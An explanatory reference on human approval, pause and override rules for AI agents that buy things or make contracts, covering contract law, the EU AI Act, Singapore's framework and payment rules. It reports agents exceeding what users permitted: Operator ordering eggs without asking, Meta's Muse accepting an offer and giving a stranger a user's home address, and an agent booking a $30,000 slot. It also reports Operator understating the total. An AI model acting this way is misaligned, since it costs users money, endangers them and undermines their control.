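# Human override and pause requirements for AI agents that spend money or make contracts

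## What does it mean for an agent to commit money without asking, and where can a person step in?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out steps towards a goal its user has set. There is no consensus on an exact definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the common features as planning, deciding and acting over several steps with some independence. Some agents can now buy goods, send payments and agree to contracts. Override and pause requirements are rules meant to let a person block, halt or undo what such an agent does with its user's money. Some are law, and others are only a payment network's terms or a developer's own policy.

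One of the first well-documented failures of such a rule was a $31.43 purchase of eggs. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a newspaper columnist, asked Operator, a web-browsing agent released by OpenAI the month before, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, which already held his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then bought a dozen for $13.19 on Instacart, a delivery service. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a $3 tip made up the rest of the total. Fowler had left his computer by then and learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone, as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025).

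OpenAI had a rule against this. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Operator*, states that the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. When Fowler complained, OpenAI replied that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun work on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

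OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report from the launch, covers 607 test tasks involving risky actions and reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. In May, with a new model behind Operator, OpenAI (2025) measured 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions, without stating how many of those the test set contained. For Operator's successor, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91.0% overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and again 100% for completing financial transactions. These are the company's own tests, and a set of purchase tasks may include few requests like Fowler's, where the user wanted no purchase. The rule to ask first also depended on the model's training, since nothing at Instacart's checkout or in the card payment made the sale wait for Fowler's answer.

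### From a recommendation to a commitment

Fowler wanted a recommendation, but Operator also ordered and paid. Recommending, ordering, paying and performing are four separate acts. Recommending means showing the user options, which binds nobody. Ordering means making or accepting an offer on the user's behalf. Paying means instructing a bank, card or wallet to move money. Performing means delivering what the parties agreed, as when the shop ships the eggs or the seller hands over the keyboard. An agent can go through all of this from one instruction. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, gives the example of a user who asks for a holiday in Argentina below a set price. The agent searches, watches prices, manages the checkout, picks the card and pays.

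What an agent can do is also separate from what its user has asked it to do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how much it decides for itself how to reach the goal. Fowler enlarged his agent's action-space by giving it his logins, which also gave it access to his saved cards. He says he didn't think about that at the time.

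Other users do mean to let the agent buy, and they give it a standing mandate, which is permission in advance to spend or contract within stated limits without approval of each transaction. Amazon's Auto Buy is a narrow mandate. In the test described in Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you*, a shopper could name a product and a target price, tick a box, and leave the rest to the software. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* adds that the software checks the price every 30 minutes, orders on the customer's default card to the default address, and notifies the customer once it has placed the order. A request stays active for up to six months. Amazon was still offering the feature in May 2026, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), along with a more cautious one that can fill a cart and leave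 the checkout to the customer.

Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* classifies price triggers of this sort as "semi-agentic", between assisted shopping, where the user approves every payment, and agents that receive only a goal and find the transactions that serve it. Freshfields describes a wider mandate than Auto Buy, a pre-funded "AI wallet" from which the agent may pay for anything up to a cap. A wider mandate leaves more choices to the agent. In an example from PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*, a traveller who lets an agent book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, but the agent may still pick a nonrefundable fare or add insurance without asking again.

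People also misjudge how much they have permitted. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that without Robb's knowledge, Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. Robb had chosen "always allow" when he connected his Marketplace profile, but believed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat a lăsat un asistent AI să negocieze o vânzare*, a Romanian summary of Associated Press reporting. He thought he had kept per-transaction approval, meaning his consent to each identified deal before it took effect, but the setting gave Muse something much closer to a standing mandate.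 Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* distinguishes permission for a task from approval of an action, but cautions that Robb's screenshots don't show why Muse treated the pickup as approved.

The most important moment in all these cases is the commitment point, when the agent's act binds its user. This is usually when one side accepts the other's offer, or when the user can no longer withdraw a payment order. This assumes that the law treats the agent's act as the user's own, a rule known as attribution. Commitment and payment can happen at different times, though at an online checkout they often fall within the same second.

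An agent can commit a person to a contract before any money moves. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells the case of Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder who told an agent to find him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. If the agent's acceptance bound him, he owed the fee before paying anything. Blocking his card would not have removed the debt, so a control that watches only payments would have come too late. Payment can also come before the contract. Suppose a shop charges the card at checkout but its terms say it accepts an order only on dispatch. A payment control would then step in before a contract exists, but a customer who cancels after being charged has to get money back from a seller who has not yet promised anything.

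### Fifty laptops

The rest of this reference uses an invented example to show the timing. A firm lets its purchasing agent spend up to €50,000 a month on equipment. The firm wants five laptops at €900 each, €4,500 in all, but the agent orders fifty for €45,000. It places the order at 02:00 and pays at 02:01 by instant transfer, a bank transfer that reaches the payee within seconds. The goods leave the supplier's warehouse at 08:00. At 09:00 a person notices that the agent has ordered forty-five laptops too many and spent €40,500 more than intended, while staying within its monthly limit.

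How far the laptop purchase gets before anyone can object depends on how closely the firm has involved a person. IMDA describes four levels of involvement, which the table applies to this purchase.

| Level | When a person must approve | The laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | A draft order for fifty waits until morning |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as making a payment; the person can also take over or pause the agent at any time | The agent prepares the purchase alone, then waits at whichever step the firm has marked as significant |
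| Agent operates, human approves | Critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount | The agent waits only if the preset amount is below €45,000 |
| Agent operates, human observes | None, though an audit may follow | Events run as described, and a person finds out at 09:00 |

IMDA's example of a significant step is a payment, but the agent in the second row places the order a minute before it pays. A firm that requires approval at the payment will find a request in the morning for €45,000 that it may already owe. The approval has to come before the order so that the firm can still refuse the purchase.

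An agent can also work at different levels for different actions. The firm's agent can spend up to its ceiling without a person's involvement but has to stop above it. OpenAI designed Operator to work at the second level, but it worked at the fourth during one egg purchase.

### Six points at which a person can act

A person can first step in before the agent acts, by setting its limits. These limits work even at 02:00, when no one is awake, but they stop only the errors that exceed them. The monthly ceiling of €50,000 lets the order for fifty laptops through. A cap of €5,000 per order would have blocked it and still allowed the order for five. But that cap would also have blocked the ten laptops the firm may want next spring. A lower cap stops more errors but interrupts more legitimate orders, and no cap on amounts can catch an order for five laptops of the wrong model.

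Approving is the most powerful of the six because the person can still cut the quantity, change the supplier or drop the purchase without anyone outside the firm having to know. The usual form is affirmative review, in which nothing happens until a person has examined the action and explicitly approved it. This causes a delay, which is seven hours here if the first person arrives at 09:00. The laptop order can wait that long, but an offer that lapses at midnight would be lost. Approval also depends on the agent asking, which Operator did not do, and on the person noticing an error such as a quantity of 50 instead of 5.

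With an objection window, the agent announces an order, waits for a fixed time, and goes ahead unless someone blocks it. Until the window closes, a person can prevent as much as they could by refusing approval, provided that someone is watching. A one-hour window that opens at 02:00 closes while the office is empty, but an eight-hour window is still open when someone arrives at 09:00. To prevent an order, the window must also open before the agent places it. Amazon's Auto Buy places the order first, then gives customers 24 hours to cancel before the item ships, so they can only prevent the delivery.

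When the alert arrived, Fowler's first thought was "What happened, and how do I stop it?" He was afraid the agent would keep buying, which a stop would prevent. A pause puts the agent's actions on hold but leaves its standing mandate in place, while a stop ends its operation or withdraws its power to spend. Both affect only what the agent has yet to do. A stop at 09:00 protects the €5,000 left in the month's budget and whatever the agent would have spent in later months, but it doesn't undo the purchase of the fifty laptops. Had someone stopped the agent in the minute between order and payment, the money would have stayed in the firm's account, though the firm would still owe it if the supplier had already accepted the order. Even then, the firm would be in a better position to negotiate than if it had to ask for €45,000 back.

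After the commitment point the firm can only try to reverse what the agent has done, by cancelling the order, recalling the payment, returning the goods or claiming a refund. Until then it could act alone, but now it needs a supplier, a bank or a legal right, and it has fewer options with each hour that passes. Before 08:00 the supplier can leave the boxes in the warehouse, if it agrees to. An hour later someone has to pay for return freight. By then the transfer may also have reached finality, the state in which the payer can no longer recall a payment under the rules of the payment system. How often an agent's mistakes are easy to undo depends partly on what it does. When OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 typical prompts, it found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe,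 including a wrong item in a food delivery order.

Reviewing a purchase afterwards cannot undo the spending or restore lost time, but it lets a person change the agent's mandate before its next order, check whether the same error has happened before, and gather evidence for a refund claim or a dispute about who bears the loss. The reviewer needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Operator reported its purchase to Fowler afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. The firm with fifty laptops should therefore compare the agent's log with the supplier's confirmation, the bank statement and the original request to see whether an employee typed fifty or the agent changed five to fifty.

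## Does the law require a person to review a purchase or contract made by an agent?

Contract law generally doesn't require a person to review what an automated system agrees to, and a contract is not invalid merely because no one did. If the firm with the fifty laptops tells its supplier at 09:00 that it owes nothing because nobody at the firm ever saw the order, that argument fails under the statutes that address it. Separate laws do require human oversight of some AI systems. The broadest is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, but it covers few of the agents that buy things and doesn't apply to any of them yet.

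### Contracts that no person has read

In the United States, the rule dates from 1999, when the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Nearly every state has since enacted it. Section 14 covers automated transactions. Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms.

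An electronic agent in this sense is any program that acts without a person's review, so the term covers an online shop's ordering software as well as a modern AI agent. When Operator bought eggs through Instacart's checkout, software acted on both sides. Section 14 also covers a person who deals with software, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing that the shop's system will complete the sale. The section removes only the objection that no person reviewed the agent's actions. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms, and a court may still find for some other reason that the parties never agreed.

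The United Nations adopted a similar rule for cross-border trade in 2005, in a convention drafted by its Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). Under Article 12 of the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, a contract between two automated systems, or between a system and a person, can't be denied legal effect just because nobody checked each step or the result. *From Code to Consent* (Kern, 2026) counts 20 countries that have ratified the Convention. It applies only when the parties have their places of business in different countries, and it excludes purchases for personal or household use. It could cover fifty laptops from a foreign supplier but not Fowler's eggs. Article 12 may reach further than the number of ratifications suggests, because some countries have copied the Convention's contract rules into domestic law without joining it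 (UNCITRAL, 2025).

UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5(1), a contract isn't invalid or unenforceable solely because no person reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. Article 5(3) applies the same rule to each action, such as an offer, an acceptance or a later notice rejecting a claim. Article 5(2), which is optional, extends the rule to contracts that software performs, for countries whose courts might otherwise doubt such contracts.

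The Model Law expressly covers systems whose output is unpredictable, which includes AI agents. Kern finds it unclear whether the drafters of the 2005 Convention meant to let autonomous systems make contracts without human review, since their explanatory note mentioned such systems only as a theoretical possibility. But Article 12 of the Convention has no exception for them, and UNCITRAL (2025), in its guide to the Model Law, describes Article 5 as refining and expanding the same rule. According to the guide, the Model Law still applies when a person supervises the system, so a firm that adds an approval step doesn't put its orders under different rules.

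Because of the words "sole ground", a party can still object to a contract for any other reason. For example, according to the guide, a contract can itself require human involvement, and Article 5 doesn't override that. The firm could agree with its supplier in advance that any order above €5,000 needs confirmation from a named employee. If the agent then ordered laptops for €45,000 without that confirmation, the firm could object on that basis. A large buyer can negotiate such a clause, but a consumer at a web checkout usually can't.

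Requirements of form are another possible objection. Kern points out that some countries, including Argentina and Belarus, require a written contract for international sales of goods, and concludes that an AI system can't make a binding declaration there. The problem is the missing paper and signature, so an electronic order typed by a person could run into it too.

### Why legislators chose this rule

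Requiring human review would have created separate contract rules for agreements made by people and by software, which UNCITRAL wanted to avoid. Its guide names non-discrimination as the principle behind the rule, meaning that the use of an automated system should not by itself change how the law treats a deal. A supplier that receives an order through its website can't see whether anyone at the buyer's firm read it. If the contract's validity depended on that, the buyer could disown it whenever prices fell, and the supplier would have no way to assess that risk.

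Automated ordering was also an established practice. UNCITRAL was already discussing computer-to-computer orders in the 1990s, and businesses later added web shops, connected devices that reorder supplies, and shopping bots. A review requirement would have put all those contracts in doubt. The question came up again with AI, because it can be hard to explain an AI system's output or to trace it to what a particular party wanted. The drafters treated such systems as tools without a will of their own, and left the words "decision" and "autonomous" out of the relevant provisions to avoid suggesting otherwise.

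When the drafters wrote the rule, businesses used automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and on platforms whose rules both parties had accepted. The drafters expected AI to take on harder negotiations and deals outside such platforms, and the rule covers those too. An agent that books a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos is an example of this newer kind of contracting, of which the drafters had few cases to study.

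International trade was another reason. Kern gives the example of a buyer whose AI system orders parts from a seller abroad. The order may be valid in the buyer's country, but if the seller's law doesn't recognise declarations by autonomous systems, the seller may be able to deny that a contract exists. National laws differ on this point. Germany has no statute, and most legal writers there treat AI as its user's tool. They infer a general intention to contract from the user's decision to put the system into service. Kern reads a United Arab Emirates statute as giving the technology itself legal capacity and making the business owner liable for what it does.

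### Separate rules on how agents are built and used

A firm can be bound by a contract and still have broken the law by leaving its agent unsupervised. Article 2(2) of the Model Law allows for this by preserving any law on the "design, commissioning, operation or use of automated systems". UNCITRAL calls it a "give way" clause, meaning that such a law prevails if it conflicts with the Model Law. Examples in the guide are consumer protection, financial regulation, data protection and AI governance. According to the guide, the Model Law does not itself require human oversight, but other laws may.

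A country could thus enact Article 5 and still require a person to approve every purchase by an AI agent above €1,000. If an agent then spent €45,000 without approval, the consequences would depend on the approval law, which might make the contract void or might fine the firm and leave the supplier's claim intact. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, the use of an automated system would not by itself excuse the firm's breach. Articles 7 and 8 address whether the agent's order counts as the firm's own and what happens if nobody could have expected it.

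No state appears to have enacted the Model Law so far, though the evidence is weak. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of 1 September has no column for it, the newest model law with a column dates from 2022, and UNCITRAL relies on governments to report what they have passed. By contrast, UNCITRAL lists 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which gives legal recognition to contracts in electronic form. Its drafters meant this to include messages that computers send without immediate human intervention.

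Article 5's rule may also reach national law indirectly. In 2025 the Commonwealth published a Model Law on Digital Trade, which covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes the model law's aim as helping member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. UNCITRAL's secretariat has also outlined a single law that would combine all the commission's electronic commerce texts. The draft, which UNCITRAL (2026) released in May, keeps the exception for laws on the design and use of automated systems and also names consumer protection and data protection.

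### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Kern names the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, as an example of a law that Article 2(2) would preserve. The Act sorts AI systems largely by their use. Its most extensive duties, which include human oversight under Article 14, apply to high-risk systems.

Providers and deployers both have oversight duties. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer, typically an organisation that uses the system in its work, must follow the provider's instructions and, under Article 26, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Someone who uses an agent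 for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer and has none of these duties.

Article 14 also lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
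- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how far each ability must go.

For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to use these powers before the system acts. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Any other high-risk system could produce thousands of results without anyone approving each one, as long as its overseers could follow what it was doing and step in.

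The power to reverse an output has limits too. A lender can replace an automated refusal with an approval because it still controls whether to make the loan. If Article 14 applied to the laptop agent, an overseer could withdraw an order that was still waiting in a queue, but once the supplier had accepted the order, Article 14 would give the firm no right to get out of the contract.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. Days before that, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

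### Shopping, procurement and credit scoring

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Ordinary shopping is not one of them, whatever the price, so an agent that buys eggs or a €5,000 watch falls outside the list. If the agent applies for a loan at the checkout so that its user can pay in instalments, the lender's software that scores the customer is high-risk, but the agent is not.

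A procurement agent is also outside the Annex III list as long as it buys goods, so Article 14 would not require anyone to oversee the laptop agent even if it ordered five hundred machines. But the list's employment area includes access to self-employment and covers AI that recruits or selects people, so an agent that screens freelance designers and picks one may be high-risk. A credit check on a supplier may also fall under Annex III if the supplier is a sole trader, but not if it is a company.

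An agent that scores consumers for credit is on the list because point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can't use this exemption, and credit scoring normally involves profiling. A lender that sets a general-purpose agent to score applicants may become the provider under Article 25 and so take on the design duties as well. Applicants may also have a right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

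An automated assessment for a €500 loan can therefore trigger Article 14 while a €45,000 purchase doesn't, because the duty is meant to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A wrong credit score can deny applicants a service they need, through software they had no part in choosing, whereas a bad laptop order mostly costs the firm that chose to use the agent. This reasoning is less convincing for consumers, who also choose their agents but may misjudge what they have permitted, as Robb did with his keyboard.

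### Should purchasing agents face a general duty?

Supporters of extending mandatory oversight can point to someone like Fowler, who can't escape a contract merely because nobody reviewed it. No general law required the agent to let him review it first. He could rely only on the developer's own policy, which failed. Supporters can also cite Article 7 of the AI Act. When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must weigh how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily people can correct or reverse the result. An agent that orders at 02:00 and pays by instant transfer looks risky by each of these criteria.

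However, the Commission couldn't by itself extend the duty to ordinary purchases. It may add a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as the risk from uses already listed. It would be hard to show that financial loss alone meets that test. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to amend the Act or pass a new law to cover ordinary purchases.

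Applying Article 14 as it stands would also not reliably prevent unwanted purchases. Operator already let its user take over, but it still bought the eggs. To prevent such an order, a law would have to require approval before each purchase and a control outside the agent that blocks the order until approval is given.

Others think the law already assumes too much human involvement. In *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, a 2026 article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Clemens argues that rules written for human buyers will slow purchasing agents down. He writes that procurement requirements for healthcare, food and financial companies assume that a person authorised each transaction. Section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires executives of listed companies to certify that they have designed and evaluated their company's internal controls. Clemens thinks it is unclear whether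 limits programmed into an agent would count as such a control, or how an auditor should treat the agent's logs, which look very different from traditional approval records.

He also criticises Regulation E, the US rule on errors in electronic fund transfers, for providing no clear framework for cases where an agent orders the wrong item or quantity. He expects companies to price this uncertainty into their products, and costly workarounds to become more likely as the industry standard the longer the uncertainty lasts.

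Clemens argues more convincingly that the rules are unclear than that they block agents' purchases. He gives no example of a purchase they blocked, and he doesn't identify the procurement requirements he has in mind. By his own account, Sarbanes-Oxley leaves the status of an agent's limits open but doesn't forbid the agent. He doesn't list contract law as an obstacle, and section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act helps to explain why. He also wants to keep protections in place. He asks regulators to confirm that customers who authorise an agent don't give up all their rights to have errors corrected, and he wants audit standards for the logs that agents produce.

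The remaining dispute is mainly about approval in advance. The consumer protection that Clemens proposes applies after the agent has bought something. It would suit a wrong carton of eggs better than the Davos speaking slot, where there may be no payment to dispute. Requiring approval for every purchase would end standing mandates. Amazon's Auto Buy would lose its purpose, since customers use it so that they don't have to be there when the price drops. A duty to provide a working stop would still allow standing mandates, because the agent can keep buying until someone stops it.

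## Which actions must wait for a person's approval?

For most purchases, the person or firm using an agent decides whether approval is needed. They usually set an approval threshold, which is the amount, type or risk of an action at which the agent must wait for a person. Unlike a cap, a threshold still lets the agent make the purchase once someone approves it. Legally binding thresholds exist mainly in payment law, mostly to prevent fraud. Laws on "high-impact" AI apply according to how a system affects people, so a high price alone doesn't bring a purchase under them.

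### Six ways to set a threshold

An amount per transaction is the simplest threshold to write down and program. A threshold of €5,000 would hold the order for fifty laptops but not an order for five. However, price is a poor guide to non-financial harm. When Meta's agent gave Matt Robb's home address to a stranger, no money left Robb's account, so no spending threshold would have triggered a request for approval.

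A firm can keep a running total of what the agent has spent over a period, or since a person last approved something. The agent must wait for approval if its next order would take the total above a limit. The firm can instead limit the number of orders.

Some actions, such as taking out credit, starting a subscription or sharing an address, may need approval whatever the price. Such a rule could have protected Robb, but the software enforcing it has to recognise the action. That is harder when an agent operates a web browser because, as IMDA notes, it can do anything there that a person can, without specifically defined tools. A firm can attach a rule to a tool called "apply for credit", but a browser agent may apply by clicking a button marked "continue".

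Another approach is to consider how easily the firm could undo an action. IMDA warns that an action may be hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, as a contract or sale does. In one of its case studies, the automation company Dayos scores requests to its IT support agent by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% are only partly reversible, and an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't act on the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Purchases are harder to sort in advance because whether they can be undone depends on the seller's terms, the payment method and timing.

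Requiring approval for the first payment to a new payee protects against fake shops and wrong account numbers. Approval requests become rarer as the list of known suppliers grows. But this rule doesn't stop the agent from ordering too much from a regular supplier.

Finally, the agent may have to wait when an action departs from normal behaviour. IMDA gives the example of a delivery route twice as long as the median. An order for fifty laptops would stand out at a firm that has never bought more than five at once, even if the order was legitimate and meant for a new office. The firm needs enough past orders to know what is normal, and orders placed by people may be the wrong comparison for an agent's orders. Freshfields points out that many fraud detection systems raise an alert when payment requests follow each other quickly, a pattern an agent can legitimately produce in seconds.

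### Ten orders for five laptops

Suppose the agent places ten orders of €4,500, each for five laptops, instead of one order for fifty. The firm still owes €45,000, but no order reaches the €5,000 threshold. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid the rule. For example, the shop may limit customers to five laptops per order, or the agent may order again each time a confirmation page fails to load.

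A limit on the running total can let the correct order through and still catch the repeats. Lowering the approval threshold for each order can't do this, because all ten orders are identical to the one the firm wanted. A threshold of €4,000 would stop the correct order along with the repeats.

The table compares four rules. In the two rules that count "since the last approval", each approval resets the total to zero. The last column assumes a busier month in which the firm wants all ten orders.

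| Approval needed above | Spent before the agent must ask | Approvals if all ten orders are correct |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 per order | €45,000, as it never has to ask | 0 |
| €10,000 since the last approval | €9,000 | 3 |
| €5,000 since the last approval | €4,500 | 5 |
| €10,000 per calendar month | €9,000 | 8 |

With a limit of €10,000 since the last approval, the agent must wait for approval before placing the third order, which would take the total to €13,500. If the orders are a mistake, the firm has bought ten laptops instead of fifty. In a month when nothing is wrong, the limit causes three interruptions. Halving it saves at most another €4,500 and adds two interruptions, each of which may also make reviewers less attentive. The monthly limit interrupts most often, because the total stays above €10,000 even after a person approves the third order, so every later order that month must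 wait too.

The firm also has to decide which purchases count toward a running total. If it has three purchasing agents and gives each its own €10,000 limit, they can together spend €30,000 before anyone has to approve an order. If it keeps a separate total for each supplier, an agent that spreads its orders over ten shops can spend far more than the limit without approval. The safest choice is one total for the whole budget, but then a large, correct order by one agent may force another to wait for approval before buying printer paper.

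### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework gives the most detailed guidance here on when agents should wait for approval. Singapore presented the original version at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as guidance to organisations. Version 1.5 followed in May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is not law, so departing from it is not in itself illegal.

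IMDA recommends approval checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, including those that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work;
- anything for which the user has asked to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

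Read literally, IMDA's list would require approval for every purchase, because any payment counts as irreversible and any contract may create liability. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a preset amount, and it warns that continuous oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It doesn't suggest an amount, so a firm with a threshold of €50 and another with a threshold of €50,000 could both claim to follow the framework, provided they had assessed the risk.

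IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't give an agent permissions beyond their own. An office manager who may sign for purchases up to €5,000 should therefore not be able to grant the laptop agent €50,000 a month.

IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default if approvers are unreachable or the firm has no approval policy for it. Under that rule, the order for fifty laptops would wait if it were placed at 02:00 with no approver available, whereas a one-hour objection window would let it through if nobody objected.

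Under the framework, firms should also track how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking, and short response times may be a sign that they are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. None of these figures is conclusive. Reviewers may rarely reject an order because the agent rarely makes mistakes, or because the threshold is so low that they mostly see harmless purchases. If the threshold is too low, the firm should raise it before blaming the reviewers.

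A firm also has to decide how long an approval lasts. In IMDA's case study of CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The agent may have to ask again if a later command looks suspicious, even if it follows an approved pattern. The length of an approval also matters for sales and purchases under Robb's "always allow" setting, because a user who approves one order from a supplier may not mean to approve the next.

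For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers controls built into the system over instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". Firms should also test before deployment whether the agent asks for approval when it should. IMDA's payroll case study, from the Hong Kong company Terminal 3, includes a built-in control. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates required by law, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, set at total base salaries plus a margin. Separate secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and logs anything outside it.

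The payroll agent has a cap rather than an approval threshold, because the hardware doesn't refer excessive transfers to a person. The director approves the conditions in advance, not each payment. This works because payroll is predictable, so the director can declare a ceiling close to the expected total. If base salaries come to €200,000 and the margin is 5%, the ceiling would still let a mistaken €10,000 through, and only the other checks could catch it. A purchasing budget is usually less predictable, so a ceiling that tight would often block orders the firm wants. The case study doesn't report how many errors the design has prevented.

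### Recurring payments in India

India has binding thresholds for payments that a customer has authorised in advance. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), in force since 21 April 2026, applies to recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI, the country's instant payment system. Customers must pass an additional authentication check, such as entering a one-time code, when they register the mandate and for the first payment. Each later payment needs another check only if it exceeds ₹15,000, or ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

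The card issuer or other provider must also notify the customer at least 24 hours before each debit, giving the merchant's name, the amount, the time and the reason. The customer can then opt out of that payment or end the whole mandate, but must pass the additional check to do so. Automatic top-ups for road toll tags and transport cards need no advance notice.

If the amount of a mandate payment can vary, customers must be able to set their own maximum for each payment. The Reserve Bank of India excludes mandate payments from any other limits the customer has set, so customers can't rely on a general daily card limit to stop one.

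The paragraph headed "Transaction limits and velocity check" sets only per-transaction limits. It doesn't limit how often or how much someone can pay over a period, as a velocity check normally would. Ten debits of ₹14,000 would therefore pass without additional authentication, although the customer would be notified of each one and could object.

These rules don't mention AI agents, and they don't cover one-off purchases such as the laptops. If they were applied to agents, a payment below ₹15,000 would go ahead unless the person objected, while one above that would need explicit approval. The 24-hour notice would suit a monthly order of printer paper better than Amazon's Auto Buy, where the price may rise again before the 24 hours are up.

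### Strong customer authentication in the EU

In the European Union, payers must normally confirm an electronic payment through strong customer authentication. They must use at least two of three elements: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Freshfields notes that an AI agent can't supply these in the conventional sense and that the current rules don't explicitly provide for authentication by a non-human.

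For remote payments, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) ties each authentication code to one amount and one payee. The payer must know both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. If someone at the firm authenticated a payment of €4,500 and the agent then changed the order to fifty laptops, the code wouldn't work for the new total of €45,000. But the code isn't tied to the goods, so if the agent asked for €45,000 from the start, the person would see the amount and the supplier's name, but not necessarily the quantity.

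One code can also cover a batch of payments, applying to the total and the named payees. If the agent holds the ten split orders until it has collected them all, a person could see one request for €45,000 instead of ten for €4,500. This would mean fewer interruptions and make the error easier to spot.

Payment providers may skip authentication for a remote payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. An agent that pays €30 each time would need a new authentication for its fifth payment under the €100 limit, or for its seventh under the five-payment limit. This restricts an agent's ability to avoid authentication by splitting an order into small payments, though the amounts are far below most business purchases.

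In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, the European Banking Authority told a bank asking about family accounts that payments by the account holder and authorised users count together towards the limit on small payments without authentication, but that each payment instrument has its own count. An agent with access to two cards could therefore make more of these payments than an agent with one.

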